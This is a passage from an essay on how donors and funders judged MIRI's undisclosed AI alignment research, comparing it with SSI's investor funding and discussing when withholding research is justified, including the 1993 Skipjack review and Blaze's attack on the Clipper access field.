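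MIRI's Duncan Sabien replied that there were two kinds of donors and that MIRI was asking only one kind for money. Some people are happy to fund a range of unusual experiments, most of which will fail, for the sake of an occasional great success. Others want to buy a specific, known product, and he thought they should give MIRI less. He repeated a colleague's joke about being on a salary because wages are for people who can demonstrate the value of their labour within an hour. He added that MIRI did not feel entitled to anyone's money.

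This is an honest way to raise funds, since nobody who gives on these terms can complain later that an experiment failed. But the reader pointed out that plenty of other charities change their projects often and still explain themselves to donors, and asked Sabien:

- which projects had been great successes, and how MIRI could tell that they had met their goals and that the goals were worthwhile
- which failures had been reasonable bets, given what MIRI knew at the time
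- what the past projects showed about the team's ability to carry out future ones
- how MIRI had divided its budget among projects, and whether it would do the same again
- whether any past projects resembled the planned ones closely enough to help donors estimate the chance of success

Speaking for himself, Sabien counted MIRI's agent foundations research and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, as clear successes. He gave the failed research push as his example of a reasonable bet. He said projects needed an owner with a clear and ambitious vision, and that small, well-defined ones worked out more often than large or vague ones. He could not describe a fixed way of dividing the budget, since MIRI decided whether something was worth doing and then looked for the resources. He also had no useful comparisons for future projects, because MIRI intended to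 try things it had never tried.

He added that when MIRI's staff estimated a project's chance of success, they seemed to be about right on average. Donors who accept long odds should want this kind of evidence most, but he gave no list of forecasts and outcomes that they could check.

Such a record matters more when each project is unlikely to succeed. If two organisations each run ten independent projects, one with a 10 per cent chance of success per project and the other with a 1 per cent chance, the first has a 35 per cent chance of failing at all ten and the second a 90 per cent chance. A donor can therefore learn fairly little from ten failures in a row. After forty projects, the chances of complete failure are about 1.5 per cent and 67 per cent, so a donor with the full list could tell the two apart quite well. A donor who sees only the successes, or only the most recent project, can't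 do this.

Sabien's distinction between donors therefore doesn't really excuse MIRI from accountability. Someone who backs many risky projects can accept that most will fail and still want to know how many there were, what they cost and how they ended. Most of that information would reveal nothing about how to build AI, and Sabien himself said fear of dangerous disclosures was not why MIRI left it out.

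### When investors replace donors

Some secret AI safety work doesn't depend on donors. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with two colleagues in 2024. The company says it wants to build safe AI that is far more capable than people, and it gets its money from investors.

By July 2026 SSI had said little about its research, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Sutskever said only that it focused on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. Investors had nevertheless valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported that the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, although SSI still had no product. SSI expected the money to increase its computing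 power tenfold within 12 months.

SSI and Nvidia did not disclose the size of their deal. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion in total, and Globes' Hebrew article *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* gave Nvidia's share as about $5 billion. The Insider reported that earlier investors had put in more than $3 billion, which would bring the total above $7 billion, so the amounts are approximate. Even so, SSI has raised roughly a thousand times as much as MIRI spent in 2019.

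Investors play the role in a company that donors play in a charity, and in some ways they are better placed to judge secret work. A large investor can ask for a private briefing, hire experts to assess it and refuse to invest if the answers are poor. It could also lose a lot of its own money if the company is a fraud. This doesn't show that SSI's investors examined its research. They may have relied mainly on Sutskever's reputation, which is the approach that Larks distrusted.

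A donor to MIRI wanted AI to be safe and expected nothing in return, whereas an investor in SSI wants the company to become more valuable. These aims can coincide, since customers may pay more for a safe product, but an investor could also profit from an unsafe one. According to Globes, some of SSI's backers were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. One of them, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, said that SSI planned to release its first language model by the end of August 2026. Such pressure makes a company accountable for producing something, but not for making it safe. Globes also expected much of Nvidia's investment to come back through SSI's purchases of its chips, so Nvidia could recover a good part of its money even if the safety research failed.

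Outsiders can infer very little from SSI's silence. Start-ups often keep their work secret whether it is going well or badly, so secrecy is much weaker evidence of failure for SSI than for a charity that used to publish. SSI's high valuation is evidence that investors expect it to make money, but not that it has found a way to make superintelligent AI safe.

Larks could not judge the quality of MIRI's undisclosed research, but the reviewer could donate elsewhere and publicly explain why. People with the same doubts about SSI can't redirect their donations, because they don't donate to it.

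## How funders judged MIRI, 2016 to 2025

Several of MIRI's funders published their reasons for giving, both before and after the nondisclosure policy. Their accounts show how they judged MIRI when they could read its research and what they relied on afterwards.

### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI, which had a budget of about $2 million a year. It found the research unusually hard to evaluate, so it asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months and recruited experts to assess them. All five results belonged to the Agent Foundations agenda. Four were about assigning sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check, and one was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

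Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four results that existed in writing. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were the outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda might make AI safer. The advisers and the staff responsible for the decision then met for a day to compare impressions. Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of the finished papers without the reviewers' names, so other donors could read the criticisms.

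Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy could fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's language models.

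Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead. It thought its own assessment might be wrong, since hardly anyone was clearly qualified to make one. Besides supporting the research, it wanted to reward MIRI for explaining the alignment problem early on, bring more people and more varied approaches into the field, and compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

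### Objections to the review

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, even if it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more discussion with its staff than they had time for. If MIRI was right, a poor review was almost no evidence about the quality of its work. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction but saw no better way to judge the work than the review and the long conversations it was already having.

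The sample was also somewhat unrepresentative. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It avoided older work partly because Christiano might have collaborated on it. Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. This may be because the work takes years to appreciate, or because people who spend years on a subject come to think it matters.

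The review was weakest on logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work. MIRI had not yet written up the result and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so none of the outside academics assessed it. Dewey and Christiano saw a private presentation and wrote reviews. Although Open Philanthropy had expert advisers and easy access to MIRI's staff, it said it would remain substantially uncertain about the result until MIRI had written it up and the reviewers could examine it properly.

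### What the logical induction paper changed

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) gives the award date as August 2016, a month before MIRI released the logical induction paper. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount.

The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone as well qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, because by then it had funded several other AI safety projects.

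The original advisers had not changed their minds, and their opinions and arguments, on balance, still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research. But it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One strong opinion from a new reader can matter a great deal to a funder looking for rare, large successes.

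The new review counts somewhat against MIRI's prediction, since the work impressed at least one demanding outsider. But Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked, and a single enthusiastic review may also be luck. If ten good researchers each had a 10 per cent chance of being very impressed by a mediocre paper, the chance that at least one would be is 65 per cent.

MIRI could have shown the finished paper to the same reviewer privately. Publication also let other donors ask their own experts, instead of having to trust an anonymous reviewer Open Philanthropy had chosen.

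Other donors still had some influence over the grant. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and the increase was conditional on other supporters providing the rest. Open Philanthropy generally avoided giving an organisation more than half its money, to keep it from depending too heavily on one funder.

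### Larger grants for research that outsiders could not read

In 2016, Open Philanthropy said it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth two years later. To renew the grant, it expected to need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant before that reassessment was due, and by the end of 2018 MIRI had stopped disclosing most of its new research.

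Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI more money than before. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* announced a two-year grant in February 2019, which an addition that November raised to $2,652,500. A grant of $7,703,750 followed in 2020. Neither announcement included a new assessment of the research. In both, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee had determined the amount.

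| Year | Grant | Main published basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | A detailed review of five results, and MIRI's wider contributions |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | A very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | The committee's combined judgment |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | The committee's combined judgment |

These four grants total about $14.6 million, and Open Philanthropy awarded about 70 per cent of that after MIRI adopted nondisclosure. As the grants grew, Open Philanthropy published shorter explanations for them.

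Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations being considered for grants. The members read materials the organisations had submitted and met to discuss them. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set each grant.

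An average gives weight to a member who feels strongly, but it also hides disagreement. The grant is $2 million if five members each propose $2 million, and also if one proposes $10 million and the other four propose nothing. Other donors would probably draw different conclusions from those two votes, but they saw only the size of the grant.

It is not known whether any committee member saw MIRI's undisclosed research. The submitted materials might have included some of it, or a member might have learned about it in conversation, but Open Philanthropy did not mention either possibility in its accounts of the committee and the two grants. Donors therefore could not tell from these accounts whether the committee had inspected the work on their behalf.

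Open Philanthropy itself warned against this kind of reliance, writing that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations had been deeper than they were. It had set up the committee partly because it found it hard to understand its large grantees well enough to oversee them. The warning covered several organisations and did not mention secrecy, but it was especially relevant to MIRI because outsiders couldn't read its main research.

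The larger grants do not necessarily mean that Open Philanthropy had become more confident in MIRI. In 2017 it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which grew to more than $7 million by 2020. But it also seems to have exceeded that share, since about two-thirds of the income MIRI listed for 2020 came from Open Philanthropy.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which collects donations and has a small team choose grants, made three much smaller grants to MIRI under the policy. Its managers gave more specific reasons than Open Philanthropy's committee did.

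The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) report announced $40,000 for MIRI, which the fund paid eight days after Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private. The managers called the research outlined in his post "one promising approach" to alignment. They had run a very short application process and did not discuss the nondisclosure policy.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, Oliver Habryka recommended another $50,000 for MIRI. He cited logical induction as a surprising result and some evidence that MIRI's methods could make progress. He was also impressed by its staff, which included experienced programmers and a core Haskell developer. Habryka thought MIRI's early researchers had shown integrity by working on alignment when it brought them neither money nor status, so he expected MIRI's stranger decisions to be right quite often even when he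 couldn't see why. He kept the grant small only because MIRI already had plenty of money.

Habryka also counted support from other funders, including Open Philanthropy, in MIRI's favour. This is reasonable if those funders have separate evidence, but less so if they rely on one another. Two years earlier, in 2017, Open Philanthropy had made an increase in its funding conditional on support from other donors. Support from many respected funders may therefore reflect less independent judgment than it appears to.

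Helen Toner explained a $100,000 grant to MIRI in the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2020 report. She wrote that MIRI was hard to evaluate because its public work did not fit neatly into an existing discipline and depended on guesses about the future of AI, and because much of its other research was not public. She nevertheless thought there was enough evidence that MIRI was doing good work, citing the team's record, some recent hires and the acceptance of one of its decision theory papers by *The Journal of Philosophy*.

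In the same report, another manager, Matt Wage, recommended $68,200 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that frequently published its findings. He expected it to be fairly clear whether the research was good, because it was public. This would help the organisation learn what was useful and help donors learn sooner whether to stop funding it. By contrast, Toner's evidence of good hires and an accepted paper could justify starting to fund MIRI but would not show donors when to stop, because it would look the same whether the private research was succeeding or failing.

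### The public fundraisers

MIRI's fundraisers give some idea of how smaller donors reacted. The 2018 campaign opened just after MIRI announced the policy.

| Fundraiser | Amount raised | Donors | Average per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $631,957 | 263 | about $2,400 |
| 2016 | $589,248 | 251 | about $2,300 |
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | about $7,000 |
| 2018 | $951,817 | 348 | about $2,700 |
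| 2019 | $601,120 | more than 259 | about $2,300 or less |

MIRI's fundraising total fell by 76 per cent from 2017 to 2019, but 2017 was an exceptional year, so the fall may overstate how strongly donors objected to secrecy. Soares (2015) had called the summer 2015 campaign MIRI's biggest so far, and MIRI raised slightly less in 2016. The 2019 total was close to both of these, and MIRI was still publishing its research in 2015 and 2016.

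Cryptocurrency explains much of the jump in 2017. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave MIRI $763,970 in ether, more than the entire 2019 fundraiser raised. Cryptocurrency prices were much lower by the 2018 fundraiser, and MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reported that only about 6 per cent of the money had come from cryptocurrency holders. The number of donors barely changed that year.

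The drop from 2018 to 2019 is a better test of the policy, because by then donors had known about it for a year. The total fell by 37 per cent and the number of donors by about a quarter. But more people gave anonymously in 2019, and MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one, so the real fall in numbers was smaller.

Matching schemes, in which someone else adds to a donor's gift, also affected the totals. In 2018, one run by professional poker players matched $229,000 of donations to MIRI, equal to about two-thirds of the drop in 2019, when MIRI took part in one scheme rather than three.

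MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists nondisclosure as one of eight factors that may have contributed to the disappointing result. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or could no longer compare MIRI with other charities, so Larks, who had declined to donate, was evidently not the only one with such concerns. The other factors included changes to American tax law, supporters leaving well-paid jobs to work on AI safety themselves, and the absence of any donation above $100,000. The total usually depended heavily on one to four large donors. MIRI did not know how much each factor mattered, and it is not possible to tell from the figures.

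The nondisclosure policy put off some donors, but nobody knows how much money MIRI lost as a result. The loss was probably small compared with MIRI's institutional grants. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant was nearly 13 times as large as the 2019 fundraiser. Smaller donors could withhold their money in protest, but they had little power to make MIRI explain itself while a committee was willing to give so much more.

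In early 2020 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, one of MIRI's larger funders, gave it $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected. MIRI did not link the shortfall to nondisclosure.

### The end of the 2017 programme

Late in 2019 MIRI described its progress on the new research as steady but the concrete results as disappointing. In December 2020 it announced that the project had "largely failed" (MIRI 2020). Soares explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved on to something else.

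MIRI candidly admitted the failure without waiting for anyone to expose it. It also chose not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it already had strong support and partly because it wanted firmer plans before appealing to donors.

But the announcement included little about the research beyond the search for an alternative to gradient descent that Soares had outlined in 2018. He was unsure whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, the problem was inherently hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Many people at MIRI, including him, still had some hope for the theory.

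MIRI did publish other research in 2020. Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside all the hypotheses the reasoner can consider. But MIRI cautioned that its public work was not representative of its research overall, which weakens one of the reasons Toner gave for the grant that April. A strong paper in decision theory showed that MIRI had talented philosophers, but it was poor evidence about a secret programme that was largely engineering.

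Later statements did not explain what had gone wrong. In 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, repeated Soares's verdict when explaining why MIRI now prioritized policy and communications. He wrote that MIRI had continued to support the 2017 research on a smaller scale during 2021 and 2022, and that technical progress on alignment, at MIRI and elsewhere, had been small compared with what was needed.

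Sabien said in 2025 that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. Soares wrote about a project that began in 2017 and was no longer MIRI's main focus by the end of 2020. Sabien may have meant the last stage of that project or a separate attempt that followed it, so a donor reading both accounts can't be sure whether MIRI had one large failure or two.

### The largest gift

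Five months after MIRI announced the failure, it received its largest donation. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MIRI could spend $2.5 million a year for four years and the remaining amount, about $5.6 million, in 2025. Buterin also made a large gift.

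The anonymous donation was worth more than all four Open Philanthropy grants combined. The donor had already given MIRI about $1 million in ether in 2017, before the nondisclosure policy, and evidently still trusted MIRI. The donor may have valued MIRI's honesty about the failure, or cared more about its people than about any particular project. Without a published explanation, other donors could learn very little from the gift about whether MIRI deserved their support.

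The donation also reduced MIRI's need to persuade anyone else, because it guaranteed several years of income that did not depend on new research results. This may have made it easier to abandon a failing approach, since MIRI didn't have to defend old plans to keep its funding.

### Whether it was a bad bet

A failed project may still have been worth funding. If a donor initially thinks a project is equally likely to have a 10 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of success, a single failure lowers the probability that the chance was 10 per cent only from 50 to 48 per cent.

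To judge the bet, a donor would need to know why MIRI expected the approach to work, what it tried and when the first serious problems appeared. It also matters which of Soares's three explanations is right, because another team might deserve money to try again if MIRI carried out a good idea badly, but would waste its time if the theory was wrong. Soares did not know which explanation was right. Publishing the work might not have settled the question, but it would have let other people investigate it.

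The 2016 review does not settle the question either. The reviewers' doubts about the usefulness of MIRI's research look fairly well founded in hindsight, since AI has continued to advance through deep learning and MIRI concluded that its later project was moving too slowly. But the reviewers assessed papers from the Agent Foundations agenda, not the project MIRI began in 2017. Open Philanthropy published no comparable review of that project, although it gave MIRI far more money while the project was under way.

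In 2023 anonymous critics on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar complaint about Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, arguing that its research was underwhelming for an organisation that had received more than $20 million from Open Philanthropy. But Redwood had published several of its projects, including an attempt to build a filter that would reliably stop a language model from describing injuries. The critics could therefore discuss particular results, and readers could judge the criticism by looking at the same papers. MIRI's December 2020 announcement contained no results from the failed project that anyone could examine.

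## When withholding is justified, and how research can be checked without publication

Critics could examine Redwood's work because Redwood was open about it. But an organisation that published everything would also release any safety result that helps people build more powerful AI. The organisation may have good reason to keep such a result private, and can still let selected outsiders check it.

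### How openness can make AI less safe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general argument for withholding in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. If AI developers share their algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are close to the lead. If the leading developer needs six months to build and test a control mechanism after the rest of its system works, it can take that time with a year's lead, but not when rivals are a few weeks behind and would overtake it. In a large enough group, at least one rival will probably carry on without adequate safeguards. The same competition discourages any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

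One argument against sharing capabilities research is that a careful developer may lose the lead it needs in order to be careful. Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. The defence of undisclosed alignment research depends on that condition. If a result helps people both to control an advanced AI system and to build one, publishing it may also reduce the careful developer's lead.

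Bostrom also gave a reason to seek outside views, which he expected to help safety work more than capabilities work. He thought developers could fool themselves more easily about their system's safety than about its capabilities, because they get more objective feedback on capabilities. He allowed that an unusually altruistic and safety-minded group might be an exception, since less conscientious outsiders could dilute its focus. MIRI could have claimed that exception, but so could any group that overestimated its own altruism and concern for safety.

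Secrecy also protects a leader who isn't careful. Krakovna (2016) asked in *Clopen AI* which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked the narrower question of whether publishing AI research makes deliberate misuse more or less likely. Their answer depends on whether the knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain only if they can apply the knowledge and could not have got it another way. The biggest gains therefore go to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. To benefit, defenders need a remedy that works and that they can spread easily.

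Whether disclosure helps defenders varies a lot by field. A software company can often fix a newly published flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically, so disclosure usually helps. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and owners had no simple remedy short of giving up master keys. Publishing a centrifuge design helps people make nuclear weapons but doesn't help anyone defend against them.

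Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse was often harder to defend against than software flaws, because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases.

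They did not weigh benefits outside security, such as scientific progress or public oversight of laboratories. Their division into attackers and defenders also fits alignment research awkwardly. The main worry there is that a company will use a safety result to build a more powerful system without enough care, but the same company may also use that result to make the system safer.

But the Goldilocks zone still applies. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, published code especially helps less capable people, whereas a strong scientific insight most helps highly capable people who could not quite have reached it on their own. For a conceptual result about optimisation, many of those people probably work at leading AI companies such as OpenAI, where Kwa's team feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread.

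### A simple rule

An organisation could decide whether to publish a result by comparing two estimates. Let *s* be the months of safety progress that publication would add, *p* the probability that the result helps capabilities research, and *c* the months by which it would speed up capabilities if it did help. Counting a month of each as equal, the organisation should publish if

*s* > *pc*

Suppose publishing a result would add 3 months of safety progress and has a probability *p* of speeding up capabilities by 12 months. If *p* is 0.1, the expected speed-up is 1.2 months and the organisation should publish. If *p* is 0.4, the expected speed-up is 4.8 months and it should withhold the result. The decision changes when *p* is 0.25.

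The calculation also depends on how soon rivals would find the result on their own. If they would find it within 6 months anyway, publication can speed them up by at most 6 months, so *c* falls to 6. Even with *p* at 0.4, the expected speed-up is then 2.4 months, and the organisation should publish. But the same correction applies to the benefit. If other safety researchers would have found the result within 2 months, *s* falls to 2 and the organisation should withhold it.

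Shevlane and Dafoe think that, in deciding whether to publish a result, it matters whether people who might misuse it could discover it themselves. But they think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than publish because another group will soon publish the same thing.

For example, two groups have the result, *p* is 0.4, and each expects the other to publish within 6 months. Each calculates an expected speed-up of 2.4 months and publishes. Together they cause an expected speed-up of 4.8 months for a gain of 3, which both would have rejected if they had decided jointly. But one group can't decide for everyone. If it withholds a result that others then publish, it delays the safety benefit and prevents very little harm.

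### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats *s* and *p* as separate, but they may rise together. A minor result might add 1 month of safety progress and have a 5 per cent chance of speeding up capabilities by 12 months. A deep one might add 6 months of safety progress and have a 60 per cent chance of the same speed-up. Under the rule, the organisation should publish the minor result, which has an expected speed-up of 0.6 months, and withhold the deep one, which has an expected speed-up of 7.2 months. An organisation that applied the rule honestly could therefore look mediocre, and Larks feared that this would make the whole field seem unproductive.

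The researchers who did the work usually estimate *p* themselves. If Kwa had used his earlier and later estimates, 45 and 15 per cent, for *p* in the first example, he would have withheld the result at first and published it later. Researchers who want recognition have a reason to guess low. Those who overrate their ideas will probably overestimate both the benefit and the danger, and those with weak results can avoid embarrassment by calling the results dangerous.

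AI companies make similar judgements. In the LessWrong discussion *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public)*, a reader quoted Anthropic as saying that it weighed each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities. It had a formal review procedure for difficult cases, but the procedure did not seem very public.

Counting months also leaves out the factor Bostrom considered most important, which is how close the competitors are to each other. He thought a change in this mattered more than a modest change in the overall speed of AI development. The rule doesn't distinguish between publication that speeds up every developer by a month, which preserves the leader's lead, and publication that speeds up only the developers behind by a month, which takes away time the leader might have spent on safety.

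An organisation can publish a withheld result later but can't withdraw a published one, which favours waiting when *p* is very uncertain, provided that someone later reconsiders the decision. Larks thought that everyone might have forgotten the result MIRI decided not to publish in 2010.

Finally, the rule assumes that the result is correct. If the result is wrong, publishing it may save its authors from spending years building on a mistake. This benefit is easy to overlook because authors would already have corrected any mistake they knew about.

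### Arrangements between secrecy and publication

Bostrom imagined an open laboratory where webcams and microphones ran permanently so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings. More practically, he pointed out that a developer can be open about its goals, plans and governance without revealing its code. Kosoy wanted something similar from MIRI.

There are also several ways to get some of the benefits of publishing a result without making it public.

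| Arrangement | Finding errors | Building on results | Contributing to the work | Informing donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider donors vouch for the work | Only if they are experts | No | No | Partly |
| Tiers of sharing | Within the chosen group | Within the chosen group | Within the chosen group | No |
| Delayed release | After the delay | After the delay | Not before release | After the delay |
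| Dated cryptographic commitment | No | No | No | Partly, once opened |
| Payment after results | No | No | No | Yes, if the donor can see the result |
| Private review | For the parts reviewers see | No | Slightly, through reviewers' advice | Yes, if the verdict is public |

Larks suggested that insider donors could vouch for secret work. How much this helps depends on how often they refuse to do so. In the earlier example, 25 of the 155 secret organisations were productive, so each had a 0.16 chance of being productive. Suppose an insider vouches for 90 per cent of the productive ones but, out of loyalty to friends, also vouches for 30 per cent of the others. An endorsement then raises the chance to only 0.37. If the insider vouches for just 5 per cent of the others, it rises to 0.78, as high as for an open organisation that has published. An outside donor would therefore want to know which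 organisations the insider had turned down, but insiders rarely announce that.

Conjecture's 2022 policy classifies projects as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, because each extra person makes a leak more likely. Staff may share a private project with named groups, such as another alignment organisation, and a public project with anyone. The policy covers information that could speed up the development of AGI, and explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Staff may tell colleagues that they are working on something secret. Taylor said MIRI had discouraged this.

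The policy makes secrecy much easier to start than to end. Anyone can ask to start a project in secret, and the company will normally agree. A secret project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. If five members each independently have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, they will be unanimous only 59 per cent of the time. This bias toward secrecy is sensible if leaks are catastrophic, but it could also keep harmless results hidden for years.

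Outside approval is still better than letting the authors estimate *p* alone. When Conjecture published the policy, it was still asking people to take part, and its suggestions included Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagreed on many things. But the approvers would decide whether a result was safe to release, so they could approve one that was harmless because it was worthless.

Delayed release eventually provides most of the benefits of publication, but the delay is effective only while other people can't reproduce the work. While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that holding back the model was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay of about one month common for software flaws. A software company uses that month to prepare a fix. Delaying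 the publication of alignment research is similarly justified only if somebody uses the time, for instance to test whether the result helps capabilities.

A dated cryptographic commitment lets an organisation prove later that it had a document on a certain date. The organisation adds a long random number to the document and runs both through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. It publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document or write a different document that produces the same string. When the organisation releases the document and the random number, anyone can run the function again and check that the strings match. Without the random number, outsiders could guess a short message, such as "the method failed", and confirm the guess by running it through the function.

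Soares could have made a commitment to his solution of the tiling agents problem in a few minutes. It would have shown what he had in 2018, but not whether the solution was right, and nobody could have built on it. An organisation could also abuse commitments by making them to ten contradictory forecasts and revealing only the successful one. To prevent this, it would have to number its commitments and promise to reveal all of them by fixed dates, which would also give donors a record of its failures.

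Paying for research only after it produces results moves the risk from the donor to the researcher, so it suits people with savings or a backer willing to wait for the money. A researcher with a dangerous result could make a dated commitment and claim the reward once the result was safe to release, but that might take decades.

Of these arrangements, only private review could both find errors and provide accountability to donors while the work stays secret. It has a longer history in cryptography than in AI.

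### The Skipjack review

In April 1993 the US government proposed a new encryption system for telephones and other devices. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Matt Blaze explains that its main component was a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper, which would give the public strong encryption while letting the police listen in with legal authority. Before two chips could communicate, they had to exchange a "law enforcement access field" (LEAF), which contained a copy of the conversation's key, encrypted so that the government would be able to unlock it.

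The chip used a secret algorithm called Skipjack, designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). Many cryptographers would not trust an algorithm they couldn't read, so the president offered outside experts access to it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency promoting the system, invited eleven people, and six declined. The five who accepted could report their conclusions publicly but could not reveal how the algorithm worked.

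Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) describe in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* how they met for three days in June, worked separately, and met again for three days in July. The designer explained every feature of the algorithm, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described the team's attempts to break it. The panel also ran its own tests, on an NSA computer and with help from NSA staff. It checked whether the encrypted output looked random, searched for weak keys, and examined Skipjack's resistance to differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes in a message affect its encrypted form.

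The panel concluded that there was no significant risk of anyone breaking Skipjack, either by a shortcut or by trying every key. Its keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for the existing standard, DES, so it had about 17 million times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 36 years before breaking Skipjack cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993.

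The conclusion about shortcuts relied heavily on the NSA. The panel said a full evaluation would take many person-years, which it did not have, so it mainly reviewed how the NSA had designed and tested the algorithm. This was reasonable, because the NSA had assigned dozens of people to attack Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. But a review of an organisation's own checking can easily miss a mistake that everyone in the organisation shares.

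The panel knew the system's security depended on more than the algorithm. It also looked at other components, but some were still being designed, so it left judging the whole system to a later report.

Blaze (1994) then showed how users could defeat the access field in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. Blaze worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories and had a prototype card that used the technology. An article in the archive of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that he tested it as an unpaid volunteer with no formal contract.

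A receiving chip would decrypt a conversation only if the access field passed a checksum. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Someone could therefore try random strings on their own device until one passed, and send that instead of the real field. The other person's chip would accept it and communicate normally, but the police would find no usable key in it.

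The panel may still have been right about Skipjack, because the attack gave no insight into breaking the algorithm, as Karn (1994) pointed out on a mailing list. NIST (1994) maintained that the technology had met its basic design objective of giving users very secure communications while still allowing lawful wiretaps. Blaze's discovery was hardly a flaw for users who wanted only security, but it was serious for the police, because the system differed from ordinary encryption in giving them access.

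The panel's two reasons for keeping Skipjack secret were that it used classified design techniques and that anyone who knew the algorithm could build devices that worked with legitimate ones but did not give the police access. Blaze achieved much the same effect without knowing the algorithm, so secrecy had not protected the part of the system that most needed checking.

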